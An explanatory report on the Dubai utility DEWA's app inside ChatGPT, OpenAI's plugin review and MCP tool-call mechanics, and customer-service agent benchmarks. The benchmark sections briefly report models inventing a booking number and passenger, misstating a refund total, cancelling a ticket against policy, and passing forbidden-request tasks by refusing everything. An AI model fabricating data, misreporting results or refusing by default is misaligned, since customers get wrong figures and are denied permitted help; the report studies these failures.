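# DEWA's customer services inside ChatGPT

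## What DEWA launched in February 2026

On 8 February 2026, the Dubai Electricity and Water Authority (DEWA), the emirate's utility, announced an official app inside ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Customers can use the app to ask about their bills, find an electric car charger or look up a DEWA office's opening hours, in ordinary language and without leaving the chat. The app was listed in OpenAI's app catalogue, then called the Apps Directory. DEWA (2026) described the launch as a world first for both a government entity and a utility.

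The Dubai Electricity Company and the Dubai Water Department merged in 1992 to form DEWA. It is the only company in the emirate that generates electricity, desalinates seawater and delivers both to homes and businesses. In its results for the first quarter of 2026, DEWA (2026) reported 1.347 million customer accounts at the end of March. Al Bayan's newspaper report *3.33 مليارات درهم ربح «كهرباء ومياه دبي» في النصف الأول بنمو 15%* (2026) adds 18,220 accounts for the second quarter, for a total of roughly 1.365 million by the end of June. The number of accounts differs from the number of people served, because one account can serve a whole household and one landlord can hold several.

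DEWA has also been listed on the Dubai Financial Market since April 2022. The Dubai government kept a majority stake when it listed, and DEWA still describes itself as a government entity, but its first-quarter results don't include the government's current stake.

DEWA has no competitor, so a new channel does not win it customers from another utility. Its services were also already online before the ChatGPT app launched. According to Al Bayan's *«كهرباء ومياه دبي»: 7.4 ملايين معاملة رقمية في النصف الأول من 2026* (2026), the digital adoption rate for DEWA's services had reached 99.5% by the end of June 2026. For most customers, then, the alternative to the ChatGPT app is DEWA's own website or phone app rather than a service counter.

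### Language models, chatbots and apps

A language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text, one small piece at a time. A chatbot such as ChatGPT uses a language model to reply to what a user types. From what they learned in training, ChatGPT's models can explain what a kilowatt-hour is or why air conditioning raises a summer bill.

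A model can't learn from training how much a particular flat in Dubai owes this month, because that number is in DEWA's billing records and changes with every bill and payment. Without access to those records, a model can only reply that it lacks the figure or, worse, generate a plausible but made-up one.

An app in ChatGPT is a connection to an outside service that fetches information or takes actions there. ChatGPT sends the service a request, and the model writes its reply using the data that comes back. When a customer asks about a DEWA bill, OpenAI runs the model and the conversation, and DEWA supplies the billing data.

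DEWA's ChatGPT app is separate from its smartphone app and from Rammas, its virtual assistant. DEWA's *Digital Services* page describes a bilingual smartphone app in which customers can view and pay monthly bills, pay a friend's bill, and activate the supply when they move into new premises. DEWA built that app and controls every screen in it, while the ChatGPT app runs inside OpenAI's interface. Rammas, which DEWA has run since 2017, also uses an OpenAI model, but customers reach it through DEWA's own channels.

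### The functions DEWA announced

According to DEWA's announcement, customers can use ChatGPT to make bill enquiries, get account details, get billing and account support, find EV Green Chargers and directions to the nearest one, and look up the locations, working hours and contact channels of Customer Happiness Centres. DEWA introduced the list with "including", so it may not be complete.

Most customers would probably try **bill enquiries** first. They should at least be able to find out how much they owe, but DEWA has not made clear in anything it has published about the app whether it can also retrieve earlier bills, split a bill into electricity and water, or show consumption by month. This matters to customers with an unexpectedly high bill, because the balance alone does not explain the increase. Al Bayan's *كهرباء ومياه دبي تنجز تحويل 21 خدمة إلى الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reported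 on 3 December that DEWA had since built an AI agent that analyses consumption data and helps identify likely causes of high use. That agent is part of DEWA's own consumption-verification service, and the article does not connect it with ChatGPT.

DEWA did not define **account details**, which could mean the account number, the address of the premises, the contact information on file or the status of the supply. It also did not say whether customers can change these details from the chat or only read them.

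**Billing and account support** is even vaguer. It could mean only general guidance like that on a help page, such as how to read a bill or whom to contact about a mistake. It could also include opening a complaint or following up a case for a named customer, which would require DEWA to let ChatGPT trigger work inside its own systems. The narrower reading requires fewer assumptions.

The **EV Green Charger locations and directions** service lets drivers ask for the nearest station in DEWA's public electric vehicle charging network and how to get there. The network had 2,223 charging points across Dubai by the end of the first quarter of 2026, including those at stations that DEWA licenses and develops with other public and private bodies. The app needs the driver's approximate location, but DEWA did not explain whether the driver types in a place or shares a location.

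**Customer Happiness Centres** are DEWA's customer service offices. The app gives their addresses, opening hours and contact details.

The list includes public information, such as charger locations and office hours, and private information, such as a customer's balance and account details. DEWA has to confirm who is asking before it releases the private information. With only the public information, the app would be little more than a directory, so most of the launch's interest and risk lies in the bill and account functions.

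The February list is short compared with the 21 services DEWA counts in all. It leaves out refunds of amounts due, no-objection certificates for infrastructure and building projects, and demolition permits, which are among the 21 according to Al Bayan's December report. It also leaves out activating the supply in a new home, which DEWA's smartphone application handles. The announcement's title, that DEWA "provides its services" through ChatGPT, therefore overstates what the text describes. In February, customers got a way to look up information and some form of support.

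### The initiative behind the app

The app is part of a larger DEWA programme called "AI Integration and Operating Services". Saeed Mohammed Al Tayer, DEWA's managing director and chief executive, described the programme as a move from traditional digital channels to services that connect with global AI platforms. Customers would reach DEWA through conversational tools such as ChatGPT and "multi-agent systems", which are groups of AI programs that divide a task between them.

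DEWA's wording allows for other chatbots. It referred to "global platforms", though ChatGPT was its only example, and mentioned a secure, unified framework for delivering services through them. If the framework is what that phrase suggests, DEWA could connect a second chatbot without starting from scratch. The announcement contains no technical description that would let an outsider check this.

Al Tayer justified the project by saying that customers are changing their habits and that AI platforms are becoming "a primary channel" for dealing with governments and service providers. He gave no figures to support this.

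The initiative is part of DEWA's broader ambition to become the world's first "AI-native utility". The term has no settled meaning, and DEWA did not define it in February. It suggests an organisation that builds its work around AI from the start instead of adding AI to existing procedures, which does not fit DEWA well because it was formed in 1992. DEWA has also been inconsistent about whether it has reached the goal. In February, Al Tayer said DEWA was moving towards it. The title of a June announcement about a staff event on AI already called DEWA "the world's first AI-native utility" (DEWA, 2026). According to Al Bayan, Al Tayer said in December that DEWA was still working towards its vision, which he now described as becoming the first AI-based service institution in the world. Without a definition, no one outside DEWA can tell which of these statements is right, so the phrase is better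 read as a slogan.

DEWA said it would add more services gradually, in line with its governance, security and privacy framework. It did not name the services or give dates.

### The text of the app's listing

The app's short public description in ChatGPT's directory gives a second account of what it does. App Tracker's *DEWA*, a page on a third-party website that records directory entries, has a copy. The site first recorded the app on 21 April 2026, about ten weeks after DEWA's announcement, and last refreshed the entry on 29 May. The April date shows only when the tracker picked up the app, so it is not evidence that the app arrived late.

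The entry lists the app as version 1.0.0, in the "Business" category, published by Dubai Electricity & Water Authority. It includes a sample question, "What is my outstanding balance?", and a description in English, followed by one in Arabic that lists the same functions. The descriptions overlap with the February announcement but differ from it in several places.

| Function | DEWA's announcement, 8 February | Listing as copied by App Tracker, 29 May |
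|---|---|---|
| Bills | Bill enquiries | Checking the outstanding amount |
| Payment | No mention | Instant payment using EasyPay |
| Account details | Yes | No mention |
| Billing and account support | Yes | No mention |
| Information on DEWA's services | No separate mention | "Explore DEWA services" |
| Charger locations | Yes | Yes |
| Directions to a charger | Yes | No mention |
| Charger availability | No mention | Yes |
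| Service centre locations | Yes | Yes |
| Service centre hours and contacts | Yes | No mention |

Some of these gaps probably mean little, because a catalogue description has to be brief and an app that can locate a service centre can presumably give its opening hours too. The absence of account details is harder to dismiss, because DEWA listed them second in February. The listing doesn't show whether DEWA left them out of the description to save space, treated them as part of the bill function, or removed them from the app.

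On paper, charger availability is a meaningful addition to charger locations. Locations change only when someone builds or removes a station, whereas availability can change from minute to minute as drivers come and go. If the app shows which chargers are currently free, it must use live data from the network. But "availability" could also mean only that a station is in service, which wouldn't tell a driver whether a charger is free.

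### Whether customers can pay

Payment is the most consequential difference between DEWA's announcement and the listing, because a mistake in paying a bill has different consequences from a mistake in looking up a balance. The announcement covers only balance lookups, while the listing also includes payment, for which it refers to EasyPay, a DEWA bill-payment service.

News reports also differed in whether they described the service as including payment. Scene Now's *Dubai Electricity & Water Authority Launches Services on ChatGPT* (2026) said customers could "check and pay" their electricity and water bills through ChatGPT. Other outlets used more cautious wording. Menon's Gulf News article, *Dubai's DEWA launches services on ChatGPT in global first for government utilities*, said customers can "access" bills, and radio station Dubai Eye 103.8's *DEWA brings electricity and water services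 to ChatGPT* said they can "check" them. The trade newsletter Middle East AI News' *DEWA becomes first utility worldwide on ChatGPT platform* used "bill enquiries", which is close to DEWA's own phrase. The headline of The Global Filipino Magazine's *Dewa services now available on ChatGPT for bill checks and customer support* also mentions bill checks but not payments.

The listing is better evidence about payment than the majority of news reports, because it names DEWA as the publisher and describes the product a customer is about to connect. Most of the reports paraphrase the same announcement, which doesn't mention payment. Based on the listing, DEWA was offering some way to pay by late May 2026 at the latest.

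It is less certain when that route became available. DEWA may have included payment from the first day and left it out of the announcement, in which case Scene Now's version is correct and the others are incomplete. DEWA may equally have added payment between February and the spring, as the first of the promised further services, although it seems not to have announced this. The phrase "pay instantly using EasyPay" also doesn't specify where the payment happens. Customers might pay inside the conversation or follow a link from the app to a DEWA payment page.

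### Additions, languages and current status

DEWA has mentioned the app in public since February without describing any new function. In the June announcement, Al Tayer repeated the claim that DEWA was the first government entity and utility to offer services through AI platforms, and the text lists the ChatGPT app among DEWA's 2026 achievements. In an August statement carried by Emarat Al Youm's *7.4 ملايين معاملة رقمية أنجزها متعاملو «كهرباء دبي» في النصف الأول* (2026), Al Tayer still described DEWA's services as available through AI platforms. These remarks suggest that DEWA still regarded the service as live, but they don't describe its contents.

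DEWA's larger AI announcements in the second half of the year were about projects other than the ChatGPT app. On 6 July DEWA (2026) reported that it had rolled out "agentic" AI, its term for software that carries out steps of the work itself, across its website, smartphone application, employee app and internal platforms, a list that does not include ChatGPT. Al Tayer nonetheless described the July project in almost the same terms as the February one, as a shift from traditional digital channels to a service system connected to global AI platforms, so it is easy to credit the ChatGPT app with advances made in other projects. In December DEWA announced that all 21 of its services now used agentic AI, but Al Bayan's detailed report on that milestone does not mention the ChatGPT app or imply that customers can request those services from a chat.

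Only payment and charger availability could therefore be new functions, since they appear in the listing but not in the announcement. The version number is weak evidence that even these were not added later. The listing still showed 1.0.0 at the end of May, and developers conventionally give that number to a first public release, but publishers differ in how strictly they number their releases.

DEWA has published no list of the languages the app supports. It described the app in both English and Arabic, but that does not prove the app works equally well in both. ChatGPT can converse in Arabic and many other languages spoken in Dubai, so a customer who asks for a balance in Arabic or Hindi may well get a sensible reply. However, material that comes from DEWA, such as the names of service centres or the wording of a bill, may exist only in the languages DEWA uses. DEWA also appears to have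 published no help page for the app, where customers would normally find a list of supported languages, instructions for connecting an account and a contact for reporting errors.

It is also unconfirmed whether customers can still find the app. The last dated record of the listing is the tracker's check of 29 May 2026. In July, OpenAI reorganised the directory and adopted the name "plugin" for the package in which it lists apps. Al Tayer's August statement, made after that change, makes a quiet withdrawal less likely, but it does not show that the app was in the directory in August or that it is still there in December.

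## How OpenAI admits and displays apps

When DEWA announced its app in February, OpenAI's directory was less than eight weeks old. OpenAI had introduced apps in ChatGPT on 6 October 2025 with seven pilot partners, including Booking.com, Spotify and the property site Zillow. According to OpenAI's *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (2025), other developers could build and test apps from that day but not yet publish them. OpenAI opened the directory and began accepting submissions on 17 December. According to OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025), the first approved apps would appear gradually in the new year, so DEWA was an early publisher. DEWA has not disclosed when it applied, or whether it used the public submission form or dealt with OpenAI directly.

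The Apps Directory had that name for less than seven months before OpenAI replaced it with a Plugin Directory on 9 July 2026 (Tech Dev Notes, *ChatGPT Web*, 2026). A plugin is a package that can contain one or more apps, "skills" (written instructions that guide the model through a task), or both. OpenAI had been building plugins separately for Codex, its coding tool, since March, and the July change merged the two catalogues. Alpic's blog post *In ChatGPT/Codex merge, OpenAI combines Apps and plugins, all based on MCP* reported a day later that existing apps had already moved across and their owners did not need to resubmit them. Alpic sells hosting for such apps. If its report is right, DEWA's app would have become a plugin without any work by DEWA.

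At its developer conference on 29 September, OpenAI announced plugin extensions, which let a plugin open as a full-screen app or a side panel inside ChatGPT. CNA's *ChatGPT maker wants to be the App Store for AI* (2026) described this as an attempt to reposition ChatGPT as an app store for AI. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the potential audience at 1.2 billion weekly users. That figure is worldwide and does not indicate how many DEWA customers use ChatGPT.

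### Getting an app approved

OpenAI has changed the submission procedure since DEWA applied. *OpenAI年度发布会实录*, by the Chinese technology outlet 赛博禅心 (2026), lists a reworked process for finding and submitting plugins among the September announcements. A utility applying today would follow the steps in OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*. DEWA's application may have differed in detail, although OpenAI already asked for technical connection details, testing guidelines, listing text and country settings in December 2025.

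The applicant first proves its identity to OpenAI, as an individual or a business, under the name it wants to display. OpenAI rejects submissions under an unverified name, according to its *Remote MCP server review requirements*. If that rule already applied in early 2026, OpenAI had checked DEWA's right to the name "Dubai Electricity & Water Authority" before customers saw it in the directory.

The applicant then uploads a package with the listing text, an icon and links to its website, customer support, privacy policy and terms of service. The subtitle can have up to 30 characters, and DEWA's "View bills, services and more." uses all of them. The full description can have up to 4,000. DEWA's is far shorter, so if the limit was similar in the spring, DEWA didn't leave out account details for lack of space.

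An app like DEWA's also needs a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, a program that the provider or a contractor runs to receive and answer ChatGPT's requests. MCP is the open standard that ChatGPT uses to connect to outside tools and data. The applicant has to prove that it controls the server's web domain by publishing text supplied by OpenAI at a set address on that domain. The identity check establishes who the applicant is, and the domain check makes it harder to attach someone else's server to that identity.

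Next, OpenAI's system connects to the server and scans its tools. A tool is one function the server offers to the model, such as looking up a balance. The scan collects each tool's name, description and accepted inputs. Automated checks flag problems for the applicant to fix.

For the review, the applicant supplies five test prompts that should work, with the expected results, and three requests that the app should not carry out. For a billing app, the test prompts might include "What is my outstanding balance?", the sample question in DEWA's listing, and the other requests might include one for a neighbour's bill. OpenAI also asks for a video of the app in use and a test account with sample data. Reviewers must be able to log in without a code sent by text message or email. A utility therefore has to create a fictional customer with fictional bills, and the login may be weaker than a real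 customer's, which is a good reason to keep the test account separate from real records.

OpenAI refers to a review team but says only that it "may perform automated scans or manual reviews", so it does not commit itself to having a person examine every part of every app. It gives no timetable and won't speed up a review on request. It lists several common reasons for rejection:

- OpenAI can't connect to the server or log in to the test account.
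- The test prompts produce wrong or irrelevant results.
- The app returns personal data that the privacy policy does not mention.
- The labels on a tool do not match what the tool does, for example when a tool that changes records has a "read-only" label.

An applicant can correct the fault and resubmit, or appeal by replying to the rejection email.

OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* also rule out impersonation and apps that work mainly as unofficial connectors to someone else's service. This helps a utility like DEWA, because a third party could otherwise offer to fetch customers' bills and collect their account details. The privacy policy must state what personal data the publisher collects, why, who receives it and how long the publisher keeps it.

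OpenAI keeps a copy of an approved app's tool definitions but not of its program, which stays on the provider's server. After publication, OpenAI scans the server daily and runs automated checks on new or changed tool definitions before they go live. However, a change to the program behind a tool takes effect immediately, before any scan. OpenAI can test how an app behaves from the outside, but the provider remains responsible for whether a balance is correct.

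A publisher must now upload a new package with a new version number to change its listing text, but it can change the server's tools without a new version. If the same rule applied in the spring, DEWA's listing, which was still at version 1.0.0 in May, had its original text, including the reference to EasyPay. That would make it more likely that the original app offered payment.

### How customers find an app

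Once OpenAI approves an app, the publisher decides when to release it. By default, customers can then find it only by searching for its name or following a direct link. The directory has browsing categories such as "Popular" and "New & Noteworthy", but an app appears on the main pages only if OpenAI selects it. OpenAI selects apps based on usefulness and user satisfaction, chooses few at launch, and does not accept requests. No published record shows whether it has selected DEWA's app.

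A DEWA customer who has never heard of the app is unlikely to find it by browsing. DEWA can make up for this by putting a direct link on its website or its bills, which takes little extra work because it already writes to every customer.

OpenAI's ranking method may also put a utility's plugin at a disadvantage. Since 21 August, recommendations have favoured plugins that people keep using after they install them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Someone might check an electricity bill once a month but open an email or calendar plugin every day. OpenAI has not explained how it measures continued use, so it is unclear whether a monthly visit would count.

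Calling an app by name is more dependable. The current procedure, according to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, is to open the plugin's page, install it and, if the app needs access to an account, sign in with the provider. The customer can then type @ and the plugin's name in a message or pick it from a menu. ChatGPT also uses installed plugins automatically when they seem relevant, so a customer who has connected DEWA may be able to ask about a bill without naming the utility.

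ChatGPT can also suggest apps that a user hasn't installed. OpenAI described this from the beginning, giving the example of ChatGPT suggesting Zillow to someone talking about buying a home. By December 2025 it was experimenting with suggestions based on the conversation, how people used apps and their preferences. According to the July release notes quoted by Alpic, ChatGPT could recommend and install plugins during a conversation, but Alpic had not yet seen it do so. After the September conference, Shipper (2026) listed automatic recommendations in *Vibe Check* among the new ways for developers to reach users.

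A suggestion from ChatGPT would matter more to DEWA than a good place in the directory, because a person in Dubai who asks ChatGPT why their bill is so high has already shown a need for the app. Whether ChatGPT suggests DEWA in that situation is unknown. If someone asks for the nearest car charger, ChatGPT might just as easily suggest a maps service. OpenAI bars publishers from writing descriptions that steer the model towards their own app and away from others.

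### Countries and plans

When OpenAI launched apps in October 2025, it made them available to logged-in users on its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans everywhere except the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, so the United Arab Emirates (UAE) was included. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers got a preview on 13 November. When the plugin directory replaced the old one in July, Alpic found it only on paid accounts, but OpenAI now offers the directory on all plans. Access to a particular plugin still depends on the user's plan and region, and on the administrator's settings if an employer or university manages the account. An employer may therefore have blocked the DEWA app on a customer's work account.

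Publishers can restrict their apps to certain countries. DEWA has not made its setting public. If it chose only the UAE, landlords who live abroad and pay the bills on a Dubai flat might not be able to install the app. OpenAI's documentation for publishers does not explain whether the restriction depends on the user's current location or the country where the user registered.

None of OpenAI's rules for apps singles out the UAE. Its release notes for 26 October mention the country only because one model does not support "UAE inference residency", which concerns where OpenAI runs its models. OpenAI adds that this restriction doesn't depend on the user's location, so it doesn't affect whether someone in Dubai can install a plugin. The best evidence that UAE customers can use the app is DEWA's announcement, which DEWA addressed to them.

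### Depending on OpenAI

OpenAI decides whether DEWA has a listing inside ChatGPT, where the listing appears and what it may contain, whereas DEWA decides what customers see on its own website. OpenAI reserves the right to remove any plugin at any time, for any reason and without notice.

OpenAI controls the format and has already changed it several times. It renamed the catalogue after DEWA had used the old name in the title of its announcement. It stopped showing screenshots in listings; DEWA's listing had four when App Tracker copied it in May. In September it announced plans to retire custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT tailored by users and organisations, and to offer their owners a way to move to plugins. An organisation that had built a public service as a custom GPT would have to migrate it on OpenAI's schedule. None of these changes is known to have harmed DEWA, but a public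 utility has to explain a broken service to its customers even when another company caused the fault.

Some of OpenAI's rules protect customers. A publisher may not offer a worse version of a feature in ChatGPT than on its own website, or charge extra for access through ChatGPT.

The risk is also limited as long as DEWA keeps its other channels. If the app disappeared from ChatGPT, customers could still see and pay their bills on DEWA's website and smartphone app. Nothing suggests that DEWA is scaling back either one, and both got its new AI features in July.

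DEWA could also reuse much of its technical work on other platforms. OpenAI built its app toolkit on MCP and released it as open source so that apps could run on any platform that adopts the standard. Anthropic's chatbot Claude, for example, has its own directory of connectors. The package publishers upload can also follow a portable format, with OpenAI's own settings in a separate block. A utility with a working MCP server could therefore connect it to a second assistant without rebuilding the link to its billing records.

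DEWA would still have to pass the second company's review, set up sign-in again and rework anything that relies on features specific to ChatGPT. Each customer would also have to find and connect the new app. Portability lets DEWA leave if OpenAI's terms become unacceptable, but it does little for customers who want to keep using ChatGPT.

DEWA does not appear to have launched on any other assistant. News coverage up to early December 2026 shows no sign of a DEWA service on Claude, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot or xAI's Grok. The press could have missed an unannounced listing in another company's directory, but DEWA presented its ChatGPT listing as a world first and would have good reason to publicise another.

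## How a question to ChatGPT becomes an answer from a utility's records

DEWA has not published the design of its MCP server, the names of its tools or a description of the billing systems behind them. But OpenAI documents how ChatGPT exchanges information with every app's MCP server, and DEWA's app has to follow the same procedure, so the general route of a question is clear.

A language model can only produce text, so it never opens DEWA's billing database itself. When a customer asks for a balance, the model writes a short structured request. Ordinary software at OpenAI sends it to DEWA's server, where a program looks up the figure. MCP sets the form of these messages, so OpenAI does not have to write special code for each company that connects. The messages use JSON, a plain-text format that pairs names with values, such as "currency" with "AED".

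### The list of tools

Before a customer asks anything, the server gives ChatGPT a list of its tools. According to OpenAI's *Plugins* documentation, each entry should have a name that describes the action, such as `get_order_status`, and an explanation of when to use the tool. An input schema defines which details the tool accepts and in what form, such as a date or one word from a fixed set. An output schema does the same for the details the tool returns.

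Each entry also has safety labels, which MCP calls annotations. The "read-only" label is for tools that retrieve information and change nothing outside the conversation. It would fit a balance lookup but not a tool that files a complaint. The "destructive" label marks tools that can do damage, for instance by deleting a record, and the "open-world" label marks tools that act on outside systems or public platforms. ChatGPT considers the labels when deciding whether to ask the customer for approval. However, the labels are only the publisher's declarations, and a read-only label does not stop a badly written program from changing a record.

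The model reads each tool's name and description as ordinary text and uses them to choose a tool that fits the customer's request. A description such as "Handles billing" would give the model little help in choosing between a balance lookup and a list of past bills. OpenAI recommends a separate tool for each distinct action instead of one tool with many unrelated modes.

A server can also supply general instructions that apply across its tools, such as looking up an account before requesting its balance. ChatGPT began reading these in May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog*. That same month, OpenAI added output schemas to its examples and began recommending them. DEWA launched its app in February, so the first version could not have relied on general instructions and may have had no output schema. DEWA has not disclosed whether it has since added either.

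### A balance enquiry, step by step

The following example uses the sample question from DEWA's listing, "What is my outstanding balance?", but the tool, customer and figures are invented.

Imagine a customer with two DEWA accounts, one for a home and one for a shop. The customer has already connected the app and has been asking ChatGPT about the air conditioning at home. The server's list includes this tool, in slightly simplified form:

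```json
{
  "name": "get_outstanding_balance",
  "description": "Use this when the customer asks how much they owe or when payment is due.",
  "inputSchema": { "account": "string" },
  "outputSchema": {
    "account": "string",
    "amount_due": "number",
    "currency": "string",
    "due_date": "date",
    "as_of": "date"
  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": true,
    "destructiveHint": false,
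    "openWorldHint": false
  }
}
```

The customer types the question. The model matches it to the tool's description, infers from the conversation that the customer means the home account, and writes a tool call:

```json
{
  "name": "get_outstanding_balance",
  "arguments": { "account": "home" }
}
```

ChatGPT sends the call to the server with an access token, a digital pass it received when the customer signed in. Depending on the customer's settings, ChatGPT may ask for approval first.

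The call contains no name or account number. In this design, the server identifies the customer from the token, so the model cannot request a stranger's balance by getting one digit of an account number wrong. OpenAI leaves checking the token entirely to the publisher, whose server must do so on every call, including whether the token has expired, was meant for this server and covers the requested action.

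If the token passes, the server finds the account that the customer calls "home" and queries the billing system. It then returns a result:

```json
{
  "structuredContent": {
    "account": "home",
    "amount_due": 412.50,
    "currency": "AED",
    "due_date": "2026-12-18",
    "as_of": "2026-12-05"
  }
}
```

The `structuredContent` part of a result holds data that the model can read and use in later calls. A result can also include `content`, usually a line of text to help the model answer, and `_meta`, which holds data for the app's visual panel. ChatGPT hides the `_meta` data from the model. OpenAI tells publishers to return only what the request needs and to keep passwords and access tokens out of all three parts.

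The model uses this result to write its reply: "You owe AED 412.50 on your home account, and payment is due on 18 December 2026." ChatGPT may show a panel with the same details next to the reply.

A search for a car charger would follow the same steps, but the location is harder to supply. OpenAI's current rules forbid apps to request GPS coordinates or street addresses. Publishers should instead rely on the approximate location that ChatGPT shares. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, this location comes from the user's internet address and indicates only a general area, such as a city or region. Knowing only that a driver is in Dubai is not enough to find the nearest DEWA charging station, so the driver probably has to name a district or landmark, or look through a list or map.

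### Where the answer can go wrong

ChatGPT replies without DEWA's records if the customer has not connected the app or the model does not match the question to the tool. It may then make up a figure or give general advice that the customer mistakes for information about their own bill. Calling the plugin by name with @ makes this less likely.

The model can also call the right tool with the wrong details. In the invented example, it guessed that the customer meant the home account. If the customer meant the shop, the reply would give an accurate balance for the wrong account. Naming the account in the reply at least lets the customer notice the mistake. When a customer has more than one account, it would be safer for the server to return all the balances or an error message requesting a specific account.

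OpenRouter, a company that passes developers' requests on to many different models, published *τ²-Bench* results in which a small Meta model acting as an airline agent started by inventing a booking number and a passenger called John Doe. The request had the correct format, so a format check alone would have let it through. A utility's server can block an invented account number by allowing access only to the signed-in customer's accounts, but it can't detect a mix-up between two of that customer's accounts.

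The record may be out of date even when the model makes no mistakes. A customer who paid through a bank in the morning may still see the old balance in the afternoon if the payment has not reached the billing system. The server might also read from a copy of the billing data that DEWA updates overnight. ChatGPT cannot detect this. The `as_of` date in the invented result would help, because the model could add that the balance does not include later payments. OpenAI tells publishers not to return timestamps and other logging data unless the request needs them, but the date of a balance is arguably part of the answer. It is unknown how current the data in DEWA's app is.

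The last risk is that the model receives a correct record and misreports it. In another of OpenRouter's examples, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, correctly moved five bookings from business class to economy but told the customer the saving was $14,965 instead of $23,553, because it had added up an incomplete list of fares. Reporting a single balance is easier because the model only has to copy one number. The risk grows when a customer asks for the total across several accounts or the change since last month and the model does the arithmetic itself. A utility can avoid much of this risk by having its server calculate the totals. Both of OpenRouter's examples involve small models well behind current ones, so they show the types of error but not how often ChatGPT makes them today.

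### Why a panel is safer than a sentence

An app can show its results in a panel, a small web page that the publisher designs and ChatGPT displays inside the conversation, such as a card with a balance or a map of chargers. DEWA's app probably includes panels, because App Tracker's copy of its listing labels the app "Interactive" and the listing had screenshots. This is not enough to tell whether a customer's balance appears in one.

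A panel can display data without relying on the model to copy it. ChatGPT passes the server's result directly to the panel, where ordinary program code displays the value of `amount_due` the same way every time. When the model writes the amount in a sentence, it generates the number piece by piece, so it will usually copy "412.50" correctly but is not guaranteed to.

This protection depends on how the publisher builds the app. OpenAI advises publishers to use one tool to fetch data and another to display it, so that ChatGPT does not redraw the panel after every lookup. In OpenAI's dice-rolling sample, the model receives the number from the first tool and passes it to the second. If a billing app handled a balance this way, the amount would pass through the model, and the panel could make a copying error look official. OpenAI's property search example avoids most of this risk because the model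 passes on only the listings' ID numbers. A utility could have the model pass on only the account label and let the server fetch the amount again for the panel.

A panel also can't correct an earlier mistake, so it would show an outdated balance or the shop's balance as neatly as the right one. Some customers may see only the model's sentence, because OpenAI asks publishers to make their tools useful without a panel.

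### How well models handle customer service

The closest public measurements of this kind of work come from tau-bench, a family of tests from the AI company Sierra. In each test, a model acts as a customer service agent with a policy manual, a set of tools and a simulated company database. A second language model plays the customer and follows hidden instructions about what to ask for. Airline customers want to change bookings or get refunds, and retail customers want to change or return orders. The telecom tasks involve faulty mobile phones, and the agent has to guide the customer through some steps because only the customer can operate the phone.

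When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. It also checks whether the agent's messages include all required information, such as the amount of a refund. The agent passes only if both are right, with no partial credit.

Early results were poor. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in 2024, completed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Models have improved a great deal since then. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), in *J-tau*, tested newer models on a corrected Japanese version and, in some cases, on the English original. They ran each task three times and reported the average share that each model completed:

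| Model and language | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI), English | 87.3% | 81.3% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI), Japanese | 84.7% | 83.0% | 90.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), Japanese | 90.7% | 84.5% | 99.4% |

OpenRouter runs the English airline test continuously on a wide range of models. The top score on 20 November 2026 was 80.0%, by GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model. That is lower than the airline scores in the table, but the two sets are not directly comparable, partly because OpenRouter uses a different model to play the customer, which it warns changes the scores.

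Some of the remaining failures come from flaws in the test. Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were invalid. Some were impossible to solve, and others had several reasonable solutions but accepted only one. On the six airline tasks that they repaired for this reason, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.8% in the original version and 77.8% in the repaired Japanese one. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page, part of a leaderboard for AI agents, lists known problems with 24 of the 50 tasks in the original airline test.

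Other faults make models look better than they are. The original scoring left out attempts in which a model repeatedly gave an empty or unreadable response. A small Qwen model therefore scored 93.3% on the airline tasks, but only 28.7% when Yano and colleagues counted those attempts as failures. The difference was small for the strongest models. Some tasks also involve a request that the airline's policy forbids, and an agent can pass them by doing nothing or by refusing every request.

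The simulated customers are a further weakness. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) studied them using tau-bench and concluded that they are unreliable stand-ins for people. OpenRouter has seen its simulated customer end a conversation early and reveal hidden instructions. Real customers have different habits, such as forgetting which email address they used or asking about two bills at once, and a high score with a simulated customer does not guarantee that an agent can handle them.

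### Succeeding every time

An average score can hide unreliability. In one run of an OpenRouter test, GPT-4o mini refused to cancel a ticket, as the policy required. In another run, it cancelled the ticket and promised a refund. Models generate text partly at random, so the same request can lead to different actions.

Tau-bench measures consistency with pass^k, the chance that a model succeeds in all of k separate attempts at the same task. Pass^1 is the ordinary success rate. To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. The estimate for that task is

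C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded. Suppose a model succeeds in three out of four attempts and k is 2. There are six ways to pick two of the four attempts, and in three of them both attempts succeeded, so the estimate is 3/6, or 50%. The researchers then average the estimates over all the tasks.

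A model with a 90% chance of success at each attempt has only about a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row, if the attempts are independent. In early tests on the retail tasks, GPT-4o's success rate fell from about 61% for one attempt to about 25% for eight in a row.

A model that averages 90% can have a pass^8 of 90%, rather than 43%, if it always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten and always fails at the tenth. This model is easier to manage, because its owner can find the failing task and remove or repair it.

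The banking test that Sierra added in March 2026 shows both patterns. In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) gave agents 97 banking tasks and 698 documents on products, procedures and tools. The average task required information from 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls, and the agents had to discover some of the tools in the documents. The best agent completed 25.5% of tasks on a single attempt, and none completed more than 13.4% four times in a row. If every task had the same 25.5% chance of success, an agent would complete only about 0.4% of them four times in a row. The agents must therefore have been fairly dependable on some tasks and almost always failed others.

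Even when Shi and colleagues gave the agents exactly the documents they needed, the best score rose only to 39.7%. The agents still struggled to combine the bank's rules with the state of the customer's account.

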